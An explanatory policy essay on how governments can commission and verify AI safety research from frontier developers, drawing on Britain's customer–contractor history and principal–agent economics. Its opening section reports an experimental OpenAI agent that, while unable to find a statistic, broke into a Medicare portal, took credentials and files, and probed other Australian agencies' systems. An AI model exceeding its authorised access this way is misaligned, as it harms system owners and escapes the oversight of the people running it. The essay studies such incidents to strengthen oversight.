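# How public funders can commission and check safety research from frontier AI developers without relying on them for information

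## Why a public funder can come to rely on the developers it pays

Governments buy some of their research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) from the companies that build the most capable systems. A *public funder* is a government department, agency or institute that pays for research with public money. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Safety research* is work to find out whether an AI system could cause serious harm, and to make that less likely. A funder that buys this research from a frontier developer knows far less about what it is buying than the developer does. Economists call this *information asymmetry*, which means that one party to a deal knows things that matter to the other and that the other cannot easily find out. The Australian government faced an unusually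 well-documented case of it in 2026, although that case involved a security breach, not a research contract.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) got into non-public files at Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the figure in published statistics. According to OpenAI's own account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent then found a way into the service behind the public Medicare statistics page and searched system information and source code for the figure. OpenAI had not authorised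 this, and nobody there noticed it for almost two months.

The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to give a detailed chronology. It uses Australian time, so it dates the breach to 19 June, although it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
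| July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a US technology firm; OpenAI begins to review its earlier runs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
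| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach |

News of the hack took 92 days to reach the Australian Prime Minister's office. OpenAI did not know about the hack for up to 54 of those days, and then knew for at least 29 days before the Australian government did. The news then took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office from elsewhere in the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mainly about OpenAI's delay, telling reporters that he was deeply disappointed by it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

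A funder has more reason to worry about the 54. If an Australian official had asked OpenAI in July for a list of incidents that affected Australian systems, the company could have answered in good faith that it knew of none. The evidence was in its records, but nobody had gone through them. OpenAI did so only after the Hugging Face attack, which outside investigators have since examined. An outsider who relies on a developer's reports therefore depends on the developer both to search its records and to disclose what it finds.

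A funder also relies on the developer to report accurately. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (the passwords and keys that open other parts of a system). Eight days later, officials repeated this assurance almost word for word in a written submission to their minister and called the incident "low impact". On 28 September, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which, according to IT-Online, included credentials in the list of what the model had retrieved from Services Australia. A longer review may have turned up more. Still, for those eighteen days the government's official understanding of this part of a breach of its own server was the company's, and it was wrong.

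Services Australia did have one source of its own, the server logs. Its staff checked them to make sure that the model's activities "were limited to what was in their notification", as quoted by Information Age. This was sensible, but it meant that OpenAI's account determined what they looked for. The logs had also not raised an alarm in June. Albanese said that the investigation would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion, and the deputy Liberal leader, Jane Hume, found it alarming that the government learned of the hack only because OpenAI notified it, according to SBS News' *Jane Hume says 'we're missing the point' on OpenAI Medicare breach* (2026).

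A funder of safety research is in one respect worse placed than Services Australia, because the agent left traces on a government server, while an experiment inside a developer leaves traces only with the developer. But unlike Services Australia, the funder can settle what it will see before it pays.

### Commissioning and scrutinising

Suppose a government, after an episode like this one, pays a developer to find out how often its own agents exceed their authorised access during training. *Commissioning* the study means choosing that question and paying for the answer, while *scrutinising* it means finding out whether the answer is right. People tend to call both "oversight", but a funder can be good at one and poor at the other.

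If a public funder commissions a study of incidents without defining "incident", the developer will define it. The definition affects the count, as the cases at four Australian bodies named in OpenAI's statement show. At Services Australia, the model ran commands on the server and took internal files. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, it obtained configuration data and operational logs by making requests through a public mapping tool that itself supplies the credentials for such requests. OpenAI's agents also found and used an exposed access key for the Victorian health department's reporting system, though the company says it is unclear whether the information should have been open to them. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they obtained appears to have been public anyway. A study that counted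 only successful intrusions into plainly closed systems would report one incident, while one that counted attempts would report more. For someone who wants to know how the model is disposed to act, the failed attempt matters about as much as the successful one.

Britain has had a rule for commissioning applied research since 1971, the customer–contractor principle, which says that a customer must specify what is wanted and pay a contractor to do it.

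Checking research takes different skills from commissioning it and, above all, different access. To check the developer's figure, somebody would have to draw a sample of the training runs, read them and classify them without knowing how the company had classified them. They might compare the result with the logs of the outside servers that the agents visited. They would also want to know how the developer had searched for incidents, since a careless search misses some and makes the figure too low. A government can check work that it never commissioned, for example when it tests a model that a company built with its own money. It can also commission a well-framed study and be unable to tell whether the result is true.

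### What the funder may have to get from the developer

To make an independent judgement, a funder needs access to the models, the internal records, expertise and computing power. The Australian case includes an example of a barrier to each.

The model that entered the Medicare portal was experimental. OpenAI used it only internally, did not intend to release it, and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. An outside team could have tested ChatGPT carefully and still learned little about this model. To check whether a result repeats, an outside team needs the same model with the same tools and safeguard settings, and only the developer can supply that. This is a particular problem for safety research, because much of what a funder wants to know concerns systems that the public never uses.

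Information Age reports that OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company has told the Australian parliament that it is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That is too many runs for people to read, so someone decides what to search for, writes the filters and picks which hits a person will look at. Each of those choices affects the final count. If a funder receives the count without the search method, it can't tell whether a low number means the events are rare or the filters missed them.

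Records are of limited use to people who cannot interpret them. After the Australian Signals Directorate heard of the breach, it contacted OpenAI's Australian team "to gain more context" on what the model had done, then helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco for five days later. The Directorate is an intelligence agency with strong technical staff, yet it still needed OpenAI to explain OpenAI's system. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes for Australian government website breach* (2026) reports that the company has since offered the affected agencies its "resources and expertise", along with an Australian taskforce to draw up policy recommendations on managing AI risks. The offer may well be useful, but it means that the company whose conduct prompted the policy would help write the advice. The alternative is to have staff who can test models independently. Prins Ralson,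 chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked "Where are those people in the plan?", as quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The same apology came with an offer of credits for government work, from OpenAI's $1 billion fund for subsidising cyber defence. Credits are a form of *in-kind support*, meaning help given as model credits, computing, access or staff time instead of money. They normally cover the use of a company's models on computers that the company controls. This hardly matters when a government is patching its websites, but it matters more when evaluators are testing the company's own models, because the developer then decides how many runs they can do and can usually see what they are running.

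These shortages make one another worse. Staff who have never worked with an unreleased model are poorly equipped to judge what access to ask for. An agency without its own computing has little use for specialists who can run large evaluations, and will struggle to keep them. The quickest remedy for any one shortage is to accept the developer's help. A funder can do this several times, with good reason each time, until it can't do any part of the work alone.

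### The public bodies

Six agencies recur in what follows, and they stand in quite different positions towards developers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests frontier models, does its own research and pays outside researchers.

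The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Its work with developers is mainly testing, under voluntary agreements.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. Its main role is supervision. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself, and the Office does that work.

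The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has commissioned research for the US military since 1958. It does not run large laboratories. Its programme managers, who each stay for a few years, define problems and pay universities and companies to work on them.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), under the Director of National Intelligence, does similar work for the US intelligence agencies. It pays separate teams to test what its contractors deliver.

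The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British body, modelled on DARPA, that Parliament created through a 2022 act. Its programme directors have wide freedom to choose what to fund. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, set out to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

### Contract, grant, testing agreement, legal duty

A developer may deal with the same government in several capacities at once, and press releases tend to call all of them "partnership". What the government can insist on depends on the capacity in which the developer is acting.

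Under a *paid contract*, the funder buys specified work. If the developer fails to deliver it, the funder can withhold payment or go to court, but the funder's position is weak on anything the contract leaves out. For example, a contract for a report on incidents gives the funder no right to the logs behind the report unless a clause grants it.

A *grant* supports work that the recipient usually proposed. The recipient must make an honest effort and account for how it spent the money, but seldom has to produce a particular result. Grants suit open-ended research, where nobody can specify the finding beforehand. They work much less well when the funder needs a definite answer from a better-informed party.

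Under a *testing agreement without payment*, the developer lets an outside body examine a model, see internal material, or place a researcher inside the company for a time as an embedded assessor. CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The outside body may learn more this way than a paying customer would, but it sees only what the developer has agreed to show, and the developer can generally end the access. Mistaking this arrangement for a contract is the most harmful of the possible mix-ups, because a funder may then plan its scrutiny around access it has no power to keep.

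A *legal duty to disclose* binds the developer whether or not anyone has paid it or signed anything. Australia had no such duty covering the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament in October that notifying was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Without such a duty, a minister's staff were working out from news coverage on 18 September how soon OpenAI might publish, and the agency's head of information security could only say that he would "seek agreement" that the company stay silent until both sides were ready.

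On 10 November the government announced that it would make reporting compulsory, in legislation it plans to introduce in 2027. A duty to report what a company knows would have applied from around 12 August, when OpenAI had documented the incident, but not during the 54 days before that. Shortening that period requires someone to read the records sooner. The Australian plan goes some way towards this. Information Age reports that the new regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, which the AI Safety Institute would carry out.

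## The customer–contractor principle and its record in Britain

The customer–contractor principle came out of a long dispute between Britain's agriculture ministry and the Agricultural Research Council (ARC), a public body that funded and ran farm research. They disagreed about who should choose the research. In 1972 the government decided that the department with the practical need should choose applied research.

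### The dispute over farm research

The government founded the Agricultural Research Council (ARC) in 1931 on the model of the Medical Research Council (MRC), and let scientists decide what to fund. According to *Cuts and the cutting edge* (Myelnikov, 2017), the agriculture ministry had campaigned to supervise the research itself, and lost. A 1956 act confirmed the council's independence. The ministry kept some laboratories and experimental farms, and never gave up its plans to take over the rest.

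Miles Parker points out in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D* (2016) that both sides wanted to raise farm output. They disagreed about who could tell which research would do so. Before the 1956 act, the minister argued that his ministry could judge the needs of farming much better than the council.

In 1970 a committee of senior officials under Paul Osmond proposed handing the council to the ministry. Sir Frederick Dainton, a chemist who chaired the government's Council for Scientific Policy, then led an inquiry. The government expected objections from Dainton, so it also asked Lord Rothschild for a report. Rothschild, a scientist, had chaired the ARC for ten years and then coordinated research at Royal Dutch Shell. He now headed the Central Policy Review Staff, which advised Edward Heath's cabinet. The government published both reports in November 1971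 in a single Green Paper (a consultation document), and in the covering note it already welcomed Rothschild's main idea.

### From need to payment

Rothschild's rule covered applied research, meaning research with a practical aim. "The customer says what he wants; the contractor does it (if he can)", he wrote, and the customer then pays. He argued that scientists, however distinguished, "cannot be so well qualified to decide what the needs of the nation are" as the people whose job is to meet those needs.

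Parker and Shergold and Grant (2008), in *Freedom and need*, describe the procedure he had in mind. It ran roughly as follows.

1. A department's policymakers identify a practical need. The department is the customer, or stands in for the eventual users, such as farmers.
2. The department's chief scientist helps them turn the need into a research programme and decide how much to spend on it.
3. The department commissions the work from a research council or another body. A separate official, the controller of research and development, manages the supply side and does not report to the chief scientist.
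4. The contractor does the work. A research council may not refuse a commission without reasons that the department accepts.
5. The department pays the cost plus a 10% surcharge, which the contractor spends on longer-term research of possible future use.
6. If the department is dissatisfied, it takes its money elsewhere.

Most of this came from Shell, where the heads of the industrial sections acted as customers and senior scientists advised them. A section head who had asked for a better process could install it and see whether it worked. Parker also points to the words "if he can", which leave room for the two sides to discuss whether science can solve the problem. Lord Bessborough, who opened a House of Lords debate on the Green Paper in February 1972, expected the chief scientist to keep that discussion going, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

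### The transfers

Rothschild proposed to fund departments' spending as customers by taking money from three research councils. The ARC would lose 77% of its government grant, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) 50% and the MRC 25%. The money would go mainly to the departments for agriculture, the environment and health, and the councils would have to earn it back through commissions. Bernard Dixon (1971) reported in The Spectator that the ARC would lose £14.5 million of its £18.7 million and the MRC would lose £5.6 million.

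Rothschild did not say where the percentages came from. The historian Stephen Davies, in *Rothschild reversed*, traces them to the Think Tank's own assessment of how much applied research each council did. But Parker notes that ten years earlier an official committee under Sir Solly Zuckerman had found that about 55% of research council spending went on applied research, whereas Rothschild's figures averaged about 25%. Rothschild later explained that his draft had included a tolerance of plus or minus 15% that was missing from the published version, but he still did not justify the 25%. Members of the Commons science committee began their inquiry in January 1972 by trying to discover "what processes of thought lay behind the Green Paper", as one of them recalled in Hansard (1973).

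In its final policy, the White Paper of July 1972, the government accepted nearly all of Rothschild's scheme but cut the transfers by about 30%, again without explaining the figure. Agriculture accounted for much of the cut, since the ARC's loss fell to £10 million, or 53% of its budget. The MRC's loss barely changed, at £5.5 million. The government planned to phase in the transfers over three years from April 1973, and Parker dates the working system to 1974. In July of that year a minister told the Commons that departments now commissioned applied research "fully in accordance with the customer/contractor principle" (Hansard, 1974). Auditors later found that this was not true of medical research.

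The controversy was large for the amount of money involved. Lord Kennet, the opposition's spokesman on science, calculated in the 1972 debate that Rothschild wanted to redirect about 1½% of all the research money spent in Britain. Departments already commissioned most government research directly, and the defence ministry had long bought research from industry in this way. Rothschild's new idea was to treat autonomous scientific bodies like industrial suppliers.

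### Objections and replies

The government received over 400 submissions on the Green Paper. Davies reports that 58% of them opposed Rothschild's proposals and 26% supported them.

Many critics appealed to the *Haldane principle*, which holds that scientists, not the departments that hope to use the results, should decide what research public money supports. The name comes from a 1918 report by Lord Haldane, a former Lord Chancellor. But Haldane, as Shergold and Grant explain, wanted departments to carry out studies that would inform their own administration, and an independent body to do medical research of more general use. Christopher Addison, the politician who planned the new health ministry, argued for this independence in 1919, warning that a keen minister "would constantly be tempted" to make sure that scientists' conclusions did not embarrass his policy.

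Rothschild replied that Haldane's views had "little or no bearing" on how to run government research in the 1970s. This was a fair reading of Haldane, and even the journal Nature called his principle archaic. But Rothschild did not answer Addison's warning, because a customer who chooses the question and controls the money can press for a particular result in any decade. Dainton took the warning more seriously and argued that departments needed advice free from "administrative and political convenience". He proposed linking departments to the research councils by giving them strong representation on the councils' committees.

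Scientists also defended their autonomy on practical grounds, saying that discoveries come from following hunches, which nobody can order. Rothschild answered that the country's needs were too urgent to leave to "a form of scientific roulette", and that he was leaving basic research alone. Bessborough said the councils would keep direct control of more than £75 million a year, out of about £109 million. Dixon, who thought the principle right for some fields and wrong for others, asked whether Whitehall could really put the secret of cancer "out to tender". Rothschild made one concession, withdrawing his near-ban on refusing commissions, and the White Paper allowed the councils to refuse them.

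The most lasting objection is that the line between basic and applied research was crude, because useful applications often come from work that nobody planned to apply. Rothschild had little patience with such discussions, although he had said in an earlier lecture that the distinction had little value. His surcharge was meant to pay for work that fell between the two categories, but Shergold and Grant report that departments had no obligation to pay it and that the councils struggled to fund research that built up their capacity. Officials also departed from his distinction. He had recommended that the ARC's animal breeding institute in Edinburgh keep its block grant because it did long-term work without a fixed application, but the government moved some 68% of the institute's budget to ministry commissions, according to Myelnikov.

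When other critics asked what the councils had done wrong, Rothschild replied that they had done nothing in particular wrong, but he wanted somebody to be accountable for what the money was meant to achieve. Bessborough also saw a lack of accountability. As he understood it, neither the government nor Parliament approved the councils' programmes in advance, and the councils reported on them only once a year, after doing the work.

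### Agriculture and the environment

In a Lords debate, Lord Kennet said the general opinion in Parliament and beyond was that the principle had worked best for agriculture and worst for the environment (Hansard, 1977). He thought this was obviously because the Agricultural Research Council had one customer, while the Natural Environment Research Council had to satisfy six ministries. He had heard of a university unit of ten people that answered to five government customers.

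It is less clear that the agriculture ministry used its new power well. With the ARC it set up a Joint Consultative Organisation, whose boards reviewed farming's research needs. In 1975 all the boards largely endorsed the existing programme. Myelnikov finds that the ministry and the ARC got on better than before, partly because neither liked Rothschild's split between pure and applied science.

In the late 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government stopped paying for research that it thought close enough to the market for industry to fund. The cuts removed about 30% of departmental funding for agricultural research. If the ministry had been commissioning what farmers and food companies needed, industry should have taken over funding for much of it, but it took over only a limited amount. Parker, who was working in the ministry at the time, concludes that officials had not been very good at choosing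 priorities and "had not noticed the failures of uptake". Companies may also have been reluctant to pay for something they had been getting free, so their response is imperfect evidence that the ministry chose badly. Still, the ministry, which had claimed since before 1956 to know the needs of farming better than the scientists did, seems not to have known whether anyone was using the research it paid for.

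### Why the medical money went back

In medicine the department barely acted as a customer. Davies has reconstructed from the archives the terms it agreed with the MRC in 1973. The department would spend all of the transferred money with the MRC, which would be "the final authority for scientific policy". The department would usually place *broad commissions*, each covering a wide field, and the council's boards would choose the projects within that field. The department kept a technical right to refuse payment for a project, but recorded that it did not intend to use it.

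The government's auditor examined these arrangements in 1977. The health departments had placed about £10 million of commissions with the MRC, but only two of these, worth £110,000 in total, specified the research. Other departments, such as the Home Office, accounted for only about 3% of the MRC's commissioned money but had placed more than 40 specific commissions. In 1979 the Commons Committee of Public Accounts concluded that the health department "had largely ceded to the MRC the customer's normal responsibility" for setting objectives. It said the government should consider dropping formal commissioning if it added nothing. Ministers decided to drop it that November, and on 1 April 1981 £13.9 million went back to the MRC, the only council to get its money back in this way.

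The usual explanation is that the department lacked the competence to commission medical research. Arthur Buller, its chief scientist from 1978, said so too. Davies finds this unconvincing because the department had run its own research programme, on subjects such as health services and social care, since the 1960s. It had required an internal customer for every project since 1967, and by 1972–73 the programme had a budget of £13.3 million. Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel, who studied the department from the inside, put more weight on the MRC's standing, which officials could not match, and its certainty that scientists should govern science. Others credit the MRC's secretary, James Gowans, who made a forceful case to the Committee of Public Accounts, but Davies read the transcripts and found that the department's top official, Patrick Nairne, conceded nothing of substance to him there. The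 MRC also complained of insecure budgets and burdensome accounting. Davies suspects it exaggerated, since it protested about a 10% cut and then forecast an underspend of about the same size.

His own explanation is that senior doctors in the department and the MRC sided with each other. A handful of medical officials and MRC figures negotiated the 1973 terms and told the department's administrators only afterwards. One of them, Douglas Black, had publicly opposed the Green Paper and was still chairing an MRC board, though the department had already chosen him as its next chief scientist. His successor, Buller, called himself "a believer in the MRC" and worked to return the money to the council. The MRC helped its case by describing its work as "biomedical research", a single programme that nobody could divide into basic and applied parts. Yet the department's research adviser had told the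 Think Tank in 1971 that half of the council's spending on public health, clinical and social medicine could be transferred to the department.

Davies's evidence on the 1973 terms is strong, because he has the documents and knows who took part in the discussions. His evidence on the 1979 decision is weaker, because he has to infer Nairne's reasons from the position Nairne was in. He also leaves open whether a determined department would have succeeded, though he shows that the officials with the authority to try did not want to. The government gave another reason in its own 1979 review, according to Shergold and Grant: limits on staff costs had kept the department from building the expertise that full commissioning would have required. This fits both Davies's account and the conventional one, since a department that did not intend to use such expertise would have had little reason to pay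 for it.

### Kogan and Henkel inside the health department

The health department had asked for an evaluation of the reforms while they were under way, and Kogan and Henkel spent seven years on it. *Who needs what from a national health research system* (Hanney, Kuruvilla and colleagues, 2010) summarises the findings. Officials rarely had the time or resources to be informed customers. Scientists often struggled to produce knowledge that policymakers could use, and policymakers struggled to take in and apply what they got. For much of the research, the real customers were the doctors and managers in the National Health Service who would have to use the results, and the department was guessing at their needs.

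Black's explanation for the broad commissions illustrates the first of these problems. He said that nobody in the department, himself included, could think of specific commissions that would use up anywhere near the £5 million. Davies calls this disingenuous, because Black had helped write the agreement that made broad commissions the default, though both may be right. Even a willing customer has to come up with a steady supply of good questions, and that takes people who know the field and have time to think about it.

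Kogan and Henkel did find some things that worked. The department set up Research Liaison Groups, in which researchers, officials and health professionals worked out topics together, and employed liaison officers to go between scientists and policymakers. The groups had mixed results, but some outlived most of the Rothschild system. Units on rolling five-year contracts also developed useful research agendas with the department. The department had encouraged many of these units to concentrate on policy, but they later ran into trouble when reviewers judged them mainly on scientific merit. A funder that changes its criteria after work has begun discourages the researchers who followed the original brief.

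### Parker's verdict

Parker credits Rothschild with making somebody accountable for public research money, but complains that this took up the time of departments' scientists. Rothschild had written that departments "do not need scientific support", only applied research with objectives fixed in advance. Parker thinks Rothschild badly underestimated how much government relies on experts to interpret what is already known. Ministers usually want an answer within a week, which is too soon for a new project that takes years.

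The damage Parker describes was greatest in the late 1980s, when the Cabinet Office and the Treasury tightened their guidance on managing contractors. The agriculture ministry broke up large programmes into many small projects, each with its own objectives. Its science staff roughly tripled, and most of the extra effort went into placing contracts. Officials put proportionally less into monitoring the work, and less still into evaluating the results or working out what they meant for policy. The scientists, he writes, "became commissioning machines". This changed only after the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis, when an official inquiry made advice the main job of government scientists again.

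He also believes that contracts discouraged open discussion between government and researchers. Researchers concentrated on delivering the agreed work and officials on enforcing the agreement, academics became defensive, and officials lost touch with people whose knowledge was more useful to them than any single report.

Parker joined the civil service in 1975, worked in the agriculture ministry for much of the period after 1983, and retired in 2012 as deputy chief scientific adviser at its successor department. He says plainly that his account is personal. He also helped to lead the reorganisation that reversed the system, so he is judging his own work when he says that matters improved. His evidence on staff time is detailed and first-hand, although the Treasury-led reforms and the ministry's large budgets probably did as much harm as Rothschild's original rule. His claim about dialogue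 is weaker. Nairne told MPs in 1979 that the reforms had improved contact between his department and the MRC, and the ministry and council that Myelnikov studied drew closer in the same years. But officials applied the principle most loosely in those places, so both cases may support Parker.

### The principle applied to AI safety

Rothschild's procedure begins with a customer that knows its own need, and a department commissioning the earlier example, the study of how often a developer's agents exceed their authorised access, would know only part of its need. The agriculture ministry knew without asking scientists that it wanted higher yields, and a department can likewise say that it doesn't want AI agents inside its servers. But it can't list the ways an unreleased model might get in, and after the Medicare breach OpenAI itself took weeks to find out that one had. Rothschild was right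 that scientists have no special authority over what the nation needs, but safety research is needed partly to learn which dangers exist, and the contractor will usually hear of those before the customer does.

The procedure also relies on the customer to recognise a good answer. Shell's section heads could do this by using the product. The agriculture ministry apparently could not, even when the work's usefulness would be visible on farms. A safety study is even harder to judge by its consequences, because the department may go a year without seeing an intrusion whether the study was careful or careless.

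Rothschild's customer could respond to bad work by going to another contractor. The health department gave up that option in 1973 when it promised all of its money to the MRC. A department that wants to know about one developer's internal models may never have that option, since no other contractor can run the study without the developer's cooperation. It would also have less financial leverage, because a safety contract would be a tiny part of a frontier developer's income, whereas Rothschild proposed giving customers control of between a quarter and three-quarters of each council's grant.

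Neither side in the 1971 argument had to deal with a contractor that had a commercial interest in the findings. Haldane's defenders worried that ministers would distort the science, and Rothschild worried that scientists would ignore the country's needs. The MRC wanted to protect its budget and its freedom, but unlike an AI developer, it did not sell a product that a bad result might keep off the market. Giving a developer the MRC's autonomy would protect the research from ministers but leave the company free to influence it.

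Part of the principle still holds despite these problems. The department can still decide what the research is for, which harms matter most and how much risk is acceptable, and it should not hand those decisions to a developer just because the developer knows more about the model. It can also name the official responsible for the question. In 1977 this allowed the auditor to show that the health department had stopped acting as a customer, by comparing the rule on who should set the objectives with files recording who had actually set them. An auditor could check safety research in the same way, by counting how many of a department's commissions state a question and how many just fund a developer's existing programme.

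Rothschild's "if he can" is also worth keeping, and deserves more weight than he gave it. In the access study, only the developer knows at the start what its logs record and which definitions of "incident" they can support, so the department has to discuss this with the company before it fixes the question. At this stage, Hanney and colleagues ask policymakers only to find the gaps in what they know, decide whether research would fill them, and define the need in outline. A department can do this without knowing the model as well as its developer does, but it needs its own scientists, so Rothschild's view that departments need research but not scientific support is the part to discard.

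## What incentives do to a better-informed contractor

A frontier developer may be able to answer a department's question and still prefer to answer only part of it, or to answer in a way that helps sell its product. Rothschild did not allow for this problem and wrote as though a contractor who could do the work would do it. Economists analyse this kind of problem with the *principal–agent model*, in which a principal pays an agent to do something, but the agent has aims of its own and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does.

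Guston (1996), in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy*, applied the model to research funding. He described science policy as a problem of delegation, in which non-scientists must get scientists to do what citizens have decided. Dietmar Braun and Barend van der Meulen have also studied relations between governments and scientists this way. Governments once dealt with the problem largely by trusting scientists. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a move from trust to "collaborative assurance", in which researchers help show their funders that they have done the work properly.

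In the study of how often a developer's agents exceed their authorised access, the developer may already know before signing the contract which training runs went badly and what its logs fail to record. It could use this *hidden knowledge* to suggest a definition of "incident", or a choice of dates, that leaves out the worst runs, and the department would see no reason to object. Once the work starts, there is also *hidden effort*, because the department can't see whether staff read 5,000 suspicious runs carefully or skimmed 500. The two problems need different remedies, since a sound definition of "incident" doesn't make staff search carefully.

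### Paying for what can be counted

A department worried about effort might pay by results, for example with a fee for each run that staff review. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how this can backfire. Their leading example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for scores draws teachers' time away from whatever the tests miss. The bonus can also make the scores less reliable by encouraging cheating. They mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

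Their proof concerns a builder who is remodelling a house. He divides his attention between things the owner can measure, such as finishing on time, and things she can't, such as attention to detail. The owner pays him

pay = F + b × measured performance

where F is a fixed fee and b is the rate of bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour costs the builder the same whichever task he spends it on, that the job is worthless if he gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and that he will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If b is above zero, an hour on the measured task always earns him more, so he spends all his time there and the job is worth nothing. If b is below zero, he neglects the measured task and works less overall. If b is exactly zero, he does not mind how he divides the hours he is willing to work, and he will divide them as the owner asks. The best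 contract is therefore a fixed fee, even when the owner has a good measure of punctuality and the builder does not mind risk.

The assumptions are extreme, but relaxing them weakens the conclusion gradually. In a more general version, a bonus can be worth paying, but it should be smaller the more the tasks compete for the agent's time, and larger if doing one task makes the other easier.

In the access study, the department can count the runs that staff review and check the delivery date. It can't readily measure how hard staff look for unlisted kinds of incident, though that search may well be the most valuable part of the work. A fee per run would encourage staff to skim, and a fee per incident would encourage them to pad the list with trivial ones. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that governments should generally use weak financial incentives because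 so many of their goals are hard to measure.

A fixed fee does not make a developer indifferent, though. In the builder's case, only the owner's payments could pull him from one task to the other. A developer also has a product to sell, and a reassuring study may help to sell it. This acts like a bonus for reassuring findings, except that the department cannot withdraw it. By paying a fixed fee, the department avoids adding a distortion of its own but does not remove the commercial one.

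Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest reducing a competing incentive by restricting the competing activity. They find that an employer should limit outside work most strictly when performance in the main job is hard to measure. By the same reasoning, the people who run a safety study should not also prepare the model for launch.

### Who decides when only one side knows

Departments usually keep the right to approve a study's design. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this kind of right *formal authority* and distinguish it from *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, an agent proposes one of several projects and the principal can overrule him. She picks the project she prefers if she knows enough to choose, and otherwise approves the agent's proposal for fear of picking something worse.

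Suppose the department learns enough to judge study designs with probability p, and the developer does so with probability d. The best design is worth V to the department. The developer's favourite is worth on average c × V, where c lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests coincide. Leaving aside the cost of becoming informed, the department can expect

V × [p + (1 − p) × d × c]

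Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%, d is 90% and c is one half. The department then makes its own choice in 10% of cases and approves the developer's proposal in 81%. In the other 9%, neither side knows enough and no study goes ahead. The department gets about half of V, even though it approves every study that goes ahead. If it could judge designs half the time, it would get about 73% of V.

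Officials in this model approve the proposal because that is sensible given what they know, not because they are lazy or corrupt. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency make approval more likely. A department that first looks at the method when the final report arrives usually has to accept the work, much as an outside examiner does who first sees a thesis when it is finished. The health department of the 1970s had formal authority in this sense over the Medical Research Council, since it had a right to refuse payment but did not intend to use it.

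The model assumes that the agent's favourite project does the principal no harm. That is too generous for safety research, because a badly designed study can falsely reassure a department. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that an uninformed principal can rule out a harmful project by refusing to approve anything until the agent gives her *hard information*, meaning evidence that she can check herself. A department that doesn't know which search method is best could still refuse to approve one until the developer shows that the method would have caught an intrusion like the one at Medicare.

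Aghion and Tirole also find that a well-informed subordinate may not want to help the principal become informed, because an informed principal may overrule him. When helping takes no effort, he does it only if the principal's favourite project would give him more than a certain share of the benefit he would get from his own. That share equals his chance of being informed, so the better informed he is, the less reason he has to help. A developer with a 90% chance of being informed would help the department only if the department's preferred study gave it more than 90% of the benefit it would get from its own.

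Closer supervision is not always better. The rise from half of V to 73% assumes that the developer's effort stays fixed, but in the full model an agent who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with tax evasion and embezzlement, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. A safety study involves both situations, so the department has some reason to give the developer freedom in suggesting risks to study, but no reason to check its figures less strictly.

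### What a sceptic can infer from silence

A department that knows little may still be able to learn the truth from a biased source. Milgrom and Roberts examine when this is possible in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Beniers, Dur and Swank explain in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) that the interested parties in that paper can conceal information but can't falsify it.

Suppose the true rate of unauthorised access is equally likely to be 1, 4, 7 or 8 per thousand runs, and the developer knows which. It can publish the rate with proof or say nothing. If officials treated silence as average, they would assume a rate of 5, so a developer with a rate of 1 or 4 would publish. Officials who anticipate this will take silence to mean 7 or 8, an average of 7.5. A developer with a rate of 7 is then better off publishing too, so silence can only mean 8. The department learns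 the rate in every case without a second source.

To reason this way, officials must know which facts matter and which way the developer would like to mislead them. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between interested parties does not generally make up for a decision-maker's lack of this knowledge. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for that knowledge.

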